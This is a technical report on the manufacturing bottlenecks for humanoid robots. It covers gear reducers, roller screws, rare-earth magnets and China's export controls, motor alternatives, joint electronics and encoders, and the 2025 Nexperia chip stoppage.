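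Some humanoids use inverted planetary roller screws, in which the rollers travel along a thread inside a long nut. This thread is the hard part to make, according to Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and key technologies in thread machining for planetary roller screw mechanism*. A tool that reaches deep into a narrow nut has to be long and thin, so it bends and vibrates. Ma and colleagues say the resulting poor quality and slow production have limited the design's use.

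Ball bearings go through a similar sequence. A factory forges or turns the two rings, hardens them, and grinds and polishes the grooves where the balls will run. To make the balls, a press squeezes short pieces of steel wire into rough spheres. Once the spheres are hardened, machines grind them and then lap them, rolling them between plates with fine abrasive. High-grade balls are round to within about a tenth of a micrometre. Sorting machines group the balls by size so that each pair of rings gets balls that fit, and the finished bearing goes through a vibration test. Large factories do most of this automatically.

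Ordinary bearings are plentiful, but many robot joints need unusual ones. A strain wave gear needs a thin bearing that bends with the oval plug, and often a crossed-roller bearing, which resists tilting as well as direct loads. Laifual makes its own non-standard bearings. A Harmonic Drive Systems subsidiary with 100 regular and 121 temporary staff makes the crossed-roller bearings, and its planned investment for the year to March 2027 will raise capacity by only 3 percent. A shortage of these special bearings could delay reducer production.

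### Makers and their expansion plans

A few companies dominate each type of part. The Japanese company Nabtesco, best known for cycloidal reducers, says it has more than 60 percent of the market for industrial-robot gears. It also makes strain wave gears in Limburg, Germany. Leaderdrive, in China, says it can make more than 1 million strain wave gears a year.

The supply of roller screws is similarly concentrated. KGG's *The application of planetary roller screws in humanoid robots and market development* (2025) says that China imports about 80 percent of its roller screws, and that leading makers including GSA, Rollvis and Ewellix have more than 70 percent of the Chinese market. GSA owns Rollvis, and Schaeffler owns Ewellix. KGG makes competing screws, which is a reason for some caution about these figures.

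Expansion plans differ sharply between Japan and China:

| Maker | Latest capacity | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Drive Systems | No current unit figure | Main Japanese plants unchanged to March 2027; US plant up 33% by December 2026 |
| Laifual Drive | 64,800 gears a month in July 2026 | 80,000 a month by the end of 2026 |
| Leaderdrive | More than 1 million gears a year | Hong Kong share sale to help pay for expansion |

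Harmonic Drive Systems is cautious because robots that use AI are spreading more slowly than it assumed in 2024. It had aimed for sales of 90 billion yen in the year to March 2027, but now aims for at least 100 billion yen in the year to March 2031. Its sales in the year to March 2026 were 59.6 billion yen, 17 percent below their peak three years earlier, so it can probably increase output without many new machines.

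Laifual ran at 95 percent of capacity in the first half of 2026, and by the end of July it had orders for more than 400,000 gears, over six months' output at the July rate. Only 10.6 percent of the gears it shipped were 52 mm or smaller, the sizes it associates with humanoids. That is about 25,000 gears in six months, enough for roughly 500 robots if each robot's hands needed 50.

World output of strain wave gears is uncertain, with estimates differing about fivefold. Denain and Rivière put it at about 12 million a year. MarketPublishers' market research report *Global Harmonic Drive Precision Gear Reducers Market Growth 2026-2032* (2026) gives 2.41 million for 2025, at an average price of $224.

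Company sales fit the lower figure better. Harmonic Drive Systems sold 46.3 billion yen of reducers in the year to March 2026, or about $309 million at 150 yen to the dollar. That is more than half of MarketPublishers' $527 million estimate of the world market, a plausible share for the longtime industry leader. At $224 each, 12 million gears would be worth $2.7 billion, and the company's share would be only 11 percent. Much of the 12 million could be cheaper gears, since Laifual's sell for roughly $75. But Leaderdrive and Laifual will be able to make only about 2 million a year between them by the end of 2026, so other makers would have to produce most of the rest.

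If the lower figure is right, the world makes enough strain wave gears for about 200,000 humanoids a year, at 12 per robot. Strain wave gears would then be scarcer than the planetary and cycloidal reducers that set the 500,000 ceiling.

Denain and Rivière nevertheless think it reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with makers' current plans. They point out that reducers need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean rooms. Laifual's output rose by 128 percent in a year. Leaderdrive sold about 110,000 gears in 2020, less than a ninth of its present capacity, and it took about two years to open a workshop that can make 500,000 a year. These cases make a doubling by 2028 look easy. They give weaker support to the tenfold to thirtyfold increase that Denain and Rivière consider plausible if demand surges, because Leaderdrive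 needed several years for a smaller expansion from a smaller base.

### The machines that cut and grind

A new gear factory must first buy hobbing, skiving and grinding machines. EMAG builds all three. The Junker Group builds grinders for robot parts, including some for the threads inside nuts. Japanese and Chinese builders sell machines for related work. At a 2026 trade fair in Shenzhen, ITES China showed Makino machining centres for planetary gear carriers and a Jingdiao machine that measures parts and corrects errors as it cuts. These machines are not grinders, and a few European and Japanese companies still dominate high-precision grinding.

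A large industry could manage the number of machines needed. One million humanoids with 12 strain wave gears each would need 12 million flexible rings. If cutting the teeth of each ring takes 15 minutes, that is 3 million machine-hours, or 500 machines running 6,000 hours a year. The other steps, the rigid rings and the roller screws would multiply that figure several times, bringing the total into the thousands.

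Delivery times are harder to establish because builders usually quote them for each order. Harmonic Drive Systems' plan for its US plant is a rough guide. The company set aside about $8.4 million for buildings, computer systems, machines and tools, with work running from January to December 2026. Those dates match the plant's budget year, so the machines may arrive much sooner. A rush of orders from many gear makers would lengthen the wait.

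A robot workforce that bought these machines would still have a large gap in closure. A thread grinder needs its own precise screws, bearings, motors and position sensors, and a steady supply of abrasive wheels. It also has to be more accurate than the parts it makes. On many precision machines, skilled workers achieve some of that accuracy by hand. They scrape tiny amounts of metal from the sliding surfaces, check the contact against a reference surface and scrape again. Robots that could run a grinder but not do this scraping could make gears for years and still depend on people for the next grinder.

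### Ways to avoid precision cutting

One option is to use less gearing. "Quasi-direct" drives pair a strong motor with a low-ratio gearbox, often a single planetary stage, which is easier to make than a strain wave gear. Shen and colleagues chose this approach for their humanoid.

With a lower gear ratio, the motor has to supply more torque. Ignoring friction, a knee that needs 100 newton-metres takes 1 newton-metre from the motor at a ratio of 100 to 1, but 10 newton-metres at 10 to 1. The same motor would need ten times the current and produce a hundred times as much heat in its coils, so the designer has to choose a larger motor with more copper and magnets. A lower ratio also makes the joint less precise. If the motor stops one degree from its target, the joint is off by a hundredth of a degree at 100 to 1 and a tenth of a degree at 10 to 1. The larger error is acceptable in a leg but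 less so in an arm that fits small parts together.

Another option is to cut the same gears faster by skiving. The Swedish toolmaker Sandvik Coromant expects skiving to replace several older gear-cutting methods and, to some extent, hobbing (*Gear manufacturing*). Skiving still needs precise machines, but fewer of them.

Schaeffler's method is a bigger change because it presses strain wave gear parts into shape in seconds instead of cutting them over several minutes. The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026) says pressing the parts uses over 75 percent less material and lowers manufacturing costs by more than 25 percent. Schaeffler says the gears match machined ones in torque and efficiency, and it plans to start production in Germany in 2027.

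Schaeffler has supplied more than 2 million pressed strain wave gears to the car industry over ten years, which is strong evidence that the process works in volume. It is weaker evidence that the gears would suit robots, whose joints may need finer positioning and a different working life. Schaeffler's announcement gives no figures for either. The presses also need hard, accurate tooling, which has to be machined.

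Makers can also form the threads of roller screws by rolling a steel shaft between hardened dies. This is much faster than grinding, but hardening the screw afterwards distorts the thread, and without a final grind the screw is usually less accurate. An encoder on the joint can correct for a small, steady error in the lead, but an uneven thread can still overload some of the rollers and shorten the screw's life.

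Plastic gears need no hardening or grinding. The small Berkeley humanoid already has printed ones, and moulding can produce them in large numbers. But common plastics are 50 to 100 times less stiff than steel, so the teeth bend more under load, and they wear and soften as they heat up. This limits plastic gears to light joints, small robots or parts that are cheap to replace. In September 2026, Harmonic Drive Systems agreed to develop a plastic strain wave gear with the Japanese company NPR-Riken, according to Daiwa Investor Relations' *ハーモニック・ドライブ・システムズ(6324)*. If it can carry enough load, it would suit fingers, which need many small gears but relatively little torque.

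## Magnets and motors

Most robot joints use motors with NdFeB magnets, which are made of neodymium, iron and boron. China makes nearly all of these magnets. If it stopped exporting them, robot makers elsewhere would have to build their own magnet industry or use motors with weaker magnets or no magnets. Such motors exist, but they would make a robot heavier, hotter or slower to react.

### Why robot joints use permanent magnets

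Designers express the force that turns a motor's rotor as a shear stress, the force on each square metre of the gap between the rotor and the coils. *Draft* (2026), a study of robot design, gives the torque as

torque = 2π × shear stress × radius² × length

At a shear stress of 20,000 pascals, a gap with a radius of 40 mm and a length of 20 mm gives 4 newton-metres of torque. Doubling the length gives 8 newton-metres, and doubling the radius instead gives 16. The shear stress is proportional to both the field and the current, so a magnet that produces a third of the field gives a third of the torque at the same current.

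Tripling the current would restore the torque, but the heat in the coils rises with the square of the current, so the motor would produce nine times as much heat. Heat also limits motors with strong magnets, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a joint may be unable to sustain a torque it can produce briefly. *AGILOped* (2025) describes a humanoid whose actuators peak at 40 newton-metres but are rated for only 18. Holding the peak would produce about five times as much heat as holding the rated torque.

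Heat is a particular problem in legs, because a standing robot's knees hold up its weight while their motors barely turn. All the electrical power then becomes heat, and a fan on the motor's own shaft would not spin. *Design and Characterization of 3D Printed, Open-Source Actuators for Legged Locomotion* (2022) found heatsinks insufficient and used two separate fans on each actuator.

Measurements on a robot arm show that a joint can shed little heat. According to *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* (2019), the arm's body lost 0.3 watts for each degree Celsius it was above its surroundings, or 0.93 watts with a fan. At those rates, 20 watts of heat would warm it by 67°C without a fan and 22°C with one. Nine times as much heat, 180 watts, would warm it by more than 190°C even with the fan.

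A permanent magnet produces its field without current, and therefore without heat. NdFeB magnets produce the strongest field for their size, so they suit joints where space and cooling are limited.

### From ore to magnet

The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Rare Earth Elements*, describes how ore becomes a sintered magnet, the strongest kind:

1. Miners crush the ore and concentrate the rare-earth minerals. Some deposits in southern China and Myanmar are clays, and miners wash the rare earths out of them with a chemical solution.
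2. A chemical plant dissolves the concentrate and removes impurities, which leaves a mixture of rare earths.
3. A separation plant splits the mixture into individual oxides. The elements are so alike chemically that this can take hundreds of stages, each moving a little more of one element from one liquid into another.
4. A refinery turns the oxides into metals, often by passing a current through molten salt.
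5. The magnet maker melts the metals with iron and boron, cools the alloy into flakes and mills them into a fine powder.
6. A press squeezes the powder into blocks in a magnetic field, which lines up the grains.
7. A furnace sinters the blocks, fusing the grains into a solid.
8. Machines cut the blocks to shape and coat them against corrosion. A strong magnetic pulse then magnetises them.

Many magnets also contain dysprosium or terbium, two "heavy" rare earths that raise a magnet's coercivity, its resistance to losing its magnetism. In an ordinary NdFeB magnet, coercivity falls rapidly above 100°C, according to *Net Shape 3D Printed NdFeB Permanent Magnet* (2016). The opposing field from the motor's coils, which is strongest at peak torque, can then demagnetize the magnet.

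The same paper reports that adding 5 to 10 percent dysprosium made a magnet about 30 percent more expensive and weakened its field. Carmakers accept this because their motors run hot. *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets* (2019) puts the magnets in a hybrid car at about 450 kelvin (177°C). A robot joint usually has to stay much cooler to protect its grease, plastics and encoder, so a designer who cools it well may be able to leave out most or all of the dysprosium. Magnets with little or no heavy rare earth are between pilot and commercial production, and the IEA lists robots among their uses.

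### How much magnet a humanoid needs

Most published estimates of the magnet mass in a full-size humanoid are between 2 and 4 kg. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives 2 to 4 kg for a robot with more than 40 motors. Adamas Intelligence, a research firm, expects about 4 kg in an advanced robot, and Sparenblek and colleagues give 2 to 3.5 kg for Optimus.

The upper end of this range is probably too high for most robots. Four kilograms spread over 40 motors is 100 g of magnets per motor. A magnet ring suited to a hip or knee, 80 mm across, 15 mm long and 3 mm thick, weighs about 85 g, and the motors in wrists and fingers are much smaller.

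Argus Media's figures are also hard to reconcile. It puts current magnet demand from humanoids below 35 tons a year and expects 50,000 to 100,000 robots in 2026. At 2 to 4 kg of magnets each, those robots would need 100 to 400 tons. Either the 35 tons describes an earlier year, or most of the robots are small ones with far less magnet material.

By any of these estimates, the world makes plenty of magnets for humanoids. Adamas Intelligence calculates that 10 billion humanoids would need 186 times the world's annual NdFeB output, so one year's output would be enough for about 54 million. That is over 100 times the ceiling that Denain and Rivière set for reducers. Cars, wind turbines and electronics already use most of the output, but a million robots would need about 2 percent of it.

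The magnets are also cheap compared with the rest of the robot. The rare-earth oxides for 3 kg of magnets containing 22 percent neodymium and praseodymium and 8 percent dysprosium would cost about $120 at the 2025 prices in Johnston's *Rare Earths* and *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, both written for the US Geological Survey (2026). Rare earths make up around 40 percent of a magnet's cost, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*, so the magnets would cost roughly $300, or 1 to 2 percent of Bank of America's estimates of a humanoid's materials cost.

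### Where the magnets come from

China's share of the magnet industry rises with each stage of production. The IEA's figures for 2024 cover neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, the four elements that matter most for NdFeB magnets.

| Stage | China's share | Other producers |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | Include the United States, Australia and Myanmar |
| Refining | 91% | Include Malaysia and the United States |
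| Sintered magnets | 94% | Japan makes about 5% |

Johnston's estimates for 2025 give China a larger share of mining, 69 percent, followed by the United States with 13 percent, Australia with 7 percent and Myanmar with 6 percent. These figures cover all the rare earths, including cheap ones that magnets do not need. For dysprosium and terbium alone, the IEA puts Myanmar's share of mining above 40 percent, but Myanmar has sent its ore to China for refining.

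Countries outside China could make more magnets, but they would need equipment as well as ore. The IEA says that few suppliers outside China make the machines for separating rare earths, casting the alloy or pressing the magnets, and that delivery can take several years. Some know-how is also scarce, including experience of making magnets to an industrial customer's specification. A robot workforce would need that experience too, and it may not be written down.

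Projects that companies outside China had announced by early 2026 would make metals, alloys and magnets containing about 18,000 tons of rare earths a year by 2035. If magnets are 30 percent rare earth, that is enough for 60,000 tons of magnets a year, or 15 million humanoids using 4 kg of magnets each. But the IEA expects this capacity to fall far short of total demand outside China, so robot makers would have to compete with carmakers for magnets.

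### China's export controls

On 4 April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers outside China had to cut production or briefly close their lines, according to the IEA. China later granted licences and exports recovered, but magnets made elsewhere still sold at a large premium.

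Tesla was among the companies affected. On an earnings call in April 2025, Elon Musk said the "magnet issue" had affected production of Optimus (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs*, 2025). Fortune reports that the motors in the robot's arms need permanent magnets because they have to fit into a small space without overheating. Musk said Tesla was working with China to get a licence. The controls did not end Optimus, since Tesla announced early production in October 2026.

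In October 2025, China announced much wider controls, adding five more rare earths and equipment and technology for processing them. These included holmium, which some magnet makers had begun to use instead of dysprosium and terbium. From December, the rules would also have applied to goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology. The maker of a humanoid assembled in Texas with Chinese magnets could then have needed a Chinese licence to sell it.

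In November 2025, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, China suspended the October controls for a year. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)).

The suspension never covered the April 2025 controls. Exporters still needed licences for dysprosium and terbium at the start of December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Johnston notes that China has begun to give selected exporters general licences, which should make regular shipments easier. The April controls do not cover NdFeB magnets that contain none of the seven elements, which gives robot makers another reason to avoid dysprosium.

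### A hip joint with ferrite magnets

Ferrite magnets consist mainly of iron oxide and need no rare earths. They are cheap, and manufacturers already use them in loudspeakers, appliances and small motors. According to the IEA, they store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as NdFeB magnets of the same size. This energy is proportional to the square of the field, so their field is about a third as strong.

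*X2-N* (2026) describes a humanoid whose hip actuator weighs 990 g, has a gear ratio of 16 to 1 and produces up to 120 newton-metres of torque. Ignoring friction, the motor supplies 7.5 newton-metres to the gears at that peak. Ferrite magnets in the same motor would reduce its torque to about 2.5 newton-metres and the torque at the hip to 40.

The designer could recover the lost torque with a motor three times as long. A motor of the same length but 1.73 times as wide would also work, because torque rises with the square of the radius. The designer could instead keep the motor's size and raise the gear ratio to 48 to 1, but the motor would then have to turn three times as fast to move the leg at the same speed. The same battery can drive the motor faster because the weaker magnets generate less opposing voltage at each speed.

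The table estimates the results, assuming that the motor accounts for 500 g of the original actuator.

| Design | Gear ratio | Actuator mass | Rotor inertia felt at the joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| NdFeB motor | 16:1 | 1.0 kg | 1 |
| Ferrite, three times as long | 16:1 | 2.0 kg | 3 times |
| Ferrite, 1.73 times as wide | 16:1 | 1.4 kg | 5 times |
| Ferrite, same size | 48:1 | 1.2–1.3 kg | 9 times |

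The mass in the last row depends on how much the extra gearing weighs. Two of X2-N's smaller actuators suggest that it does not weigh much. One has a gear ratio of 36 to 1, weighs 360 g and produces 20 newton-metres, while the other has a ratio of 72 to 1, weighs 410 g and produces 40. Doubling the ratio thus adds 14 percent to the mass, which would imply about 1.2 kg for the hip. *Draft* analysed a catalogue of actuators and found that gear ratio barely affected mass for a given output torque. This suggests that extra gearing weighs about as much as the motor it saves, which points to a slightly higher figure for the hip.

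High gearing is the lightest way to use ferrite, but the extra inertia would be a serious drawback in a leg. The gearing also adds friction, which makes force harder to control precisely, as *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) explains. A slow arm or a waist joint could tolerate both.

These estimates may be somewhat pessimistic, because designers can arrange ferrite magnets to concentrate their field in the gap. But strong currents demagnetise ferrite more easily than NdFeB, which limits short bursts of torque.

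### Iron nitride magnets

Iron nitride contains only iron and nitrogen, and in theory it could make magnets almost as strong as NdFeB. A magnet's strength is usually measured by its energy product. The IEA puts iron nitride's theoretical energy product at 35 to 40, compared with 30 to 45 for NdFeB magnets with little heavy rare earth and 3 to 5 for ferrite. But the IEA places iron nitride between the laboratory and pilot production, and says heat can damage it and its durability is unproven.

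The American company Niron Magnetics is more optimistic. One of its executives told Janes that it had "developed and commercialised" a rare-earth-free magnet (Cushman, *Niron Magnetics brings rare earth-free magnets to US market*). In January 2026, Niron and Bimotal showed prototype motors for vehicles and robot actuators (S&P Global, *CES 2026*). A prototype shows that the magnets can run a motor, but not how much torque a joint could sustain while hot.

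Niron's first large factory is due to start production in 2027. It should make 1,500 tons of magnets a year, and the company plans a second plant with a capacity of 10,000 tons (Argus Media's *Niron secures $150mn loan for RE-free magnet plant* (2026)). If iron nitride could replace NdFeB kilogram for kilogram, the first plant could supply 375,000 humanoids a year at 4 kg each. Each robot would need more iron nitride if Niron's magnets are well below the material's theoretical strength.

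### Motors without magnets

Three kinds of motor need no permanent magnets. Each is sold for cars or industrial machines, which use much larger motors than a robot joint does. Their performance there is a poor guide to how well they would work in a robot, because the advantage of permanent magnets grows as motors get smaller.

An induction motor has metal bars in its rotor, and the changing field from the coils drives a current through them. This current produces the torque but also heats the rotor, which is hard to cool because it is inside the motor. Small induction motors are much less efficient than large ones. The international IE3 standard requires about 95 percent efficiency from a typical 75-kilowatt motor but only about 65 percent from a 0.12-kilowatt one. A small NdFeB motor often reaches 80 to 90 percent.

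At 85 percent efficiency, the NdFeB motor would use about 24 percent less electricity than the small induction motor for the same work. That is within the IEA's estimate that rare-earth motors save 20 to 40 percent compared with ordinary ones. For the largest motors, the saving would be only a few percent.

Wound-field motors replace the magnets with coils on the rotor, and some electric cars use them. The coils need a steady current, which reaches the rotor through sliding contacts or a wireless link. The current for each magnetic pole is

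current × turns of wire = field × gap ÷ μ₀

where μ₀ is a physical constant, about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶. Producing a field of 0.8 tesla across a gap of 0.5 mm takes about 320 amperes in total, for example 3.2 amperes through 100 turns. At 5 amperes per square millimetre, each coil needs 64 square millimetres of copper. A car motor has room for this. A joint motor 80 mm across with 20 poles has less than 13 mm of circumference for each pole, so the coils would make the rotor much thicker, heavier and hotter. A design with fewer poles would have more room, but it would need thicker iron.

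A switched reluctance motor has a plain steel rotor with teeth. The drive electronics switch on one set of coils after another, and each set pulls the nearest teeth into line. The rotor is cheap, tough and easy to make. However, the torque comes in pulses, which cause noise and vibration, and it is not proportional to the current. Many robots estimate the force at a joint from the motor current, so with this motor they would need better control software or an extra torque sensor.

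NdFeB actuators would be hard for any of these motors to match. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) compares a new design with a commercial actuator used in legged robots. The new design has a calculated torque of 37 newton-metres per kilogram, about 68 percent more than the commercial actuator's 22. If switching to ferrite made the commercial actuator 30 percent heavier without changing its torque, that figure would fall to about 17. A magnet-free motor would probably do worse in a small joint, though it could work well in a conveyor, a pump or a machine tool.

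### Winding and assembling motors

A motor factory stamps slotted rings from thin steel sheets, stacks them and insulates the slots. It then winds copper wire around the teeth between the slots, connects the wire ends and sets the coils in resin. Other machines glue magnets to the rotor. Many factories magnetise them after gluing, because magnetised magnets snap together and attract steel dust. Finally, the factory balances the rotor, inserts it among the coils and tests the motor.

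Machines can do all of these jobs, and large plants that make motors for cars and appliances automate most of them. Robots were already assembling servo motors at Fanuc in 1983. Winding is the most specialised step. A needle winder lays wire in the slots through a hollow needle and controls the wire's tension. If each winder took two minutes per motor and ran 6,000 hours a year, about 220 winders could wind enough motors for a million humanoids a year, at 40 motors each.

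Factories that make many different motors in small batches need more workers. Each design needs its own tooling and winding program, and workers may still route and solder the thin wires by hand. Makers of humanoid robots have this problem now because a single robot can contain several sizes of motor and designs change quickly. Larger production runs would justify more automation, but people would still have to set up the winding machines and clear broken wires.

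### What a robot without rare earths would weigh

To extend the hip example to a whole robot, suppose a 70 kg humanoid has 24 kg of motors, gears, screws and magnets, and switching to ferrite with higher gearing makes these parts 30 percent heavier, adding about 7 kg. The joints must then be stronger to carry the extra weight, which makes them heavier again. If their mass rises in proportion to the robot's, the robot ends up at about 83 kg. With the longer motors instead, which double the actuator's mass, it would reach nearly 150 kg, so a designer would have to choose the higher gearing or accept a weaker robot.

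An 83 kg humanoid would move more slowly and run for less time on each charge, but it could still work in a factory. Arms bolted to the floor could carry the extra weight more easily. The machines around them could use induction motors, as many already do. Magnets are therefore not a hard barrier to closure. Robots could be made without rare earths, though they would be heavier and perform worse, or robots could learn to run the separation plants and furnaces that make NdFeB magnets.

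Changing the motors takes time, though. A robot maker that lost its magnet supply would have to redesign its joints, retune their control software and order new tooling, but a refused export licence can stop deliveries within weeks. For the next few years, the export controls could delay robot production outside China, even though the world makes enough magnets for far more robots than manufacturers are building.

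## Chips, encoders and power electronics

The electronics that drive a humanoid's motors contain several hundred cheap chips. A separate computer with a much more advanced processor runs the AI model. The factories that make these chips are among the most expensive in the world.

### The electronics of one joint

The American chipmaker Texas Instruments (2025) designed a circuit board 70 mm across that drives a 1-kilowatt robot joint from a 48-volt supply. The board's microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, has two processor cores. One calculates the voltage for each of the motor's three sets of coils, and the other exchanges data with the rest of the robot.

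Power transistors apply that voltage by switching on and off, and the microcontroller sets the average voltage by changing how long they stay on. A coil that gets 48 volts a quarter of the time receives 12 volts on average. The transistors typically switch 8,000 to 32,000 times a second, according to Texas Instruments' *Motor Control in Humanoid Robots* (2025).

A motor has three sets of coils, each with a pair of transistors, so it needs six transistors. If both transistors in a pair were on together, they would short-circuit the battery. The electronics therefore leave a gap of a few hundred billionths of a second between turning one off and turning the other on, as Allegro MicroSystems' *Power, Precision, and Safety* explains.

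A microcontroller cannot supply the burst of current that a large transistor needs to switch quickly, so a gate driver supplies it. Allegro's driver delivers up to 2.4 amperes. On the Texas Instruments board, the drivers and transistors share three packages.

Current sensors measure the voltage across a resistor in each coil's circuit. At 50 amperes, a 0.001-ohm resistor gives 0.05 volts. A constant error in this reading makes the torque rise and fall as the motor turns, which causes vibration and wear. The three currents always add up to zero, so two sensors can be enough, but the Texas Instruments board has three.

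The encoder measures where the rotor's magnets are. Torque is greatest when the coils' field is at right angles to the rotor's, and it falls with the cosine of any error in that angle. In a motor with 10 pairs of magnetic poles, a 1-degree error at the shaft becomes a 10-degree error between the fields, which reduces torque by 1.5 percent. A 6-degree error at the shaft halves it.

### How encoders measure an angle

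A magnetic encoder has a small magnet on the end of the shaft and a chip facing it. Fierce Electronics' *Understanding integrated Hall effect rotary encoders* describes a chip with four sensors in a circle, each producing a voltage proportional to the magnetic field. Subtracting the signals of opposite sensors gives two waves, a sine and a cosine, and the chip calculates

angle = arctan(sine signal ÷ cosine signal)

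A magnetic encoder uses the signs of its two signals to determine which quarter of the turn the shaft is in. If the magnet weakens as it warms up, both signals shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same.

Optical encoders shine light through a disc with clear and opaque sectors. In the simpler kind, called incremental (Kester, 2008, *Optical Encoders*), a counter adds up the pulses of light as the disc turns. It loses track of the angle if the power fails or dirt blocks a pulse. An absolute encoder has a different pattern in every sector, so it can read the angle as soon as it switches on. The patterns usually follow a Gray code, in which neighbouring sectors differ by only one bit, so a sensor that misreads the boundary is wrong by one step.

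An n-bit encoder divides a turn into 2ⁿ steps. The table shows how far a fingertip 0.7 m from the shoulder moves when the shoulder turns by one step.

| Resolution | Steps per turn | Size of a step | Movement at the fingertip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 0.088° | 1.07 mm |
| 14 bits | 16,384 | 0.022° | 0.27 mm |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 0.0055° | 0.07 mm |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 0.00034° | 0.004 mm |

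An encoder's error can be much larger than one step, because the magnet may be off-centre or the sensors slightly mismatched. A miniature 12-bit encoder in RLS's *rotary and linear motion sensors* is accurate to 0.3 degrees, which can put the fingertip off by up to 3.7 mm. That is too much for fitting small parts together, unless the robot corrects the error with cameras or touch.

Putting the same encoder on the motor, before a 100:1 reducer, cuts the error it contributes to 0.04 mm. But a motor encoder cannot detect bending or play in the gears, which is another reason many joints have a second encoder after the reducer. RLS now sells a unit that combines both encoders, according to Industrial News' *RLS encoder reduces robotic joint complexity*.

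Large industrial arms need finer measurement. For ABB's IRB 6710 to return to within 0.03 mm of the same point at its full reach of 2.95 m, a joint has to repeat its angle to about 0.0006 degrees. That takes an encoder with roughly 20 bits per turn at the joint, or 13 bits on a motor with 100:1 gearing. Nikon's *Absolute Encoders* lists optical encoders with up to 27 bits per turn, far more than the arm needs.

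### Counting the chips in a humanoid

A humanoid can have more than 70 joints and up to 600 power switches, according to *Infineon Technologies Motor Control Solutions for Humanoid Robots*, a page by the distributor Mouser about the German chipmaker Infineon. Seventy motors with six transistors each account for 420 of those switches. The battery, charger and voltage converters could use many of the rest.

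No published parts list gives a total chip count, but the Texas Instruments board allows a rough estimate. It has one microcontroller, three power stages and three current-sensing chips, and it reads two encoders. Counting each encoder as one chip, and adding two network chips and an assumed four for power supply and safety, gives 15 chips per joint.

| Part of the robot | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
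| 30 body joints | 450 | 15 per joint |
| 40 hand motors | 87 | One driver and one encoder per motor, one microcontroller for every six |
| Battery, cameras, sound and networking | 100 | Assumption |
| AI computer | 20 | Assumption |
| Total | 657 | |

If the designer used separate transistors and gate drivers instead of combined packages, the total would be about 1,000.

Almost all of these are mature-node chips, made with older, coarser processes, typically 28 nanometres or larger. Infineon, Texas Instruments, STMicroelectronics, Renesas and onsemi make microcontrollers and power chips, and Allegro specialises in sensors and motor drivers. All About Industries' *How Infineon powers the joints of humanoid robots with GaN* reports that the kinds of chips Infineon sells cost about $500 per robot on average, not counting the AI processor. That is about 3 percent of the $17,000 that Bank of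 America's analysts expect a humanoid's materials to cost in 2030.

The AI computer is usually a ready-made module. Infineon's presentation *Humanoid robotics* (2025) lists Nvidia's Jetson modules, Raspberry Pi boards and Rockchip processors as possible robot "brains". Of these, only the Jetson modules are meant for large AI models. Nvidia designs its processors but has no chip plants. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's most advanced processors, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the memory supply. Robot makers therefore have very few possible suppliers for the AI computer, compared with many for a joint's electronics.

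### The Nexperia stoppage

A shortage of even cheap chips can stop a factory. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple parts such as transistors, diodes and basic logic chips. Cars use them in systems such as windscreen wipers and electric windows. S&P Global Mobility (2025) estimates that Nexperia supplies about 5 percent of the world's automotive silicon discretes (single transistors and diodes).

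In September 2025, the Dutch government restricted Wingtech's control of Nexperia on national security grounds. China responded on 4 October by restricting exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there, Just Auto reports. Nexperia makes the silicon wafers for many of its chips in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70 percent of its shipments had come from a packaging plant in Dongguan, southern China. Tom's Hardware reports that Nexperia also stopped sending wafers to its Chinese packaging plant that month (*Europe's carmakers warn of chip shortage as Nexperia halts China-bound wafer shipments*).

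Car production suffered within weeks. Honda closed its Mexican plant on 28 October, 24 days after the export restrictions began, and halved output at its Canadian one (Transport Topics' *Global Carmakers Brace for Production Cuts on Chip Shortage* (2025)). Toyota reported little effect at the time. The damage at other companies continued into November, as Chiang, in *Nexperia chip disruptions continue to weigh on global automakers*, describes:

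| Factory | Effect in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Bosch, Salzgitter, Germany | 300–400 of 1,300 staff on leave |
| Bosch, Ansbach, Germany | About 650 of 2,500 staff on leave or similar arrangements |
| Bosch, Braga, Portugal | About 2,500 of 3,300 staff on leave or changed hours |
| Nissan, Kyushu, Japan | 900 fewer cars in one week, with a cut of 1,400 planned for the next |

Infineon, onsemi, ROHM, Renesas and STMicroelectronics all make parts equivalent to Nexperia's. S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* says carmakers' suppliers could substitute these parts without major redesigns, but that no single company was likely to replace Nexperia's whole range, so buyers had to find different suppliers for different parts.

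Each substitute also needed approval. Automotive transistors have to pass stress tests, some of which run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A part that has already passed still has to work in the customer's circuit, and its maker needs spare capacity. Europe's carmakers warned that approving new suppliers and setting up production could take several months, while their stocks would last only a few weeks (electrive's *Automotive industry warns of production disruptions amid semiconductor crisis* (2025)). Yole Group's *Under the hood* attributes Volkswagen's unusual speed in finding another supplier to a plan the company had made in advance.

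China lifted its restrictions on civilian shipments on 9 November 2025, but Nexperia had already split in two, leaving the Chinese side without European wafers and the Dutch side without the Chinese packaging plants. Nexperia China began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and reached risk production, an early stage before full-scale manufacturing, in July and August 2026. Its head told Yicai Global that its three main product lines would have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of the year (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). Replacing a source of even simple wafers therefore took most of a year.

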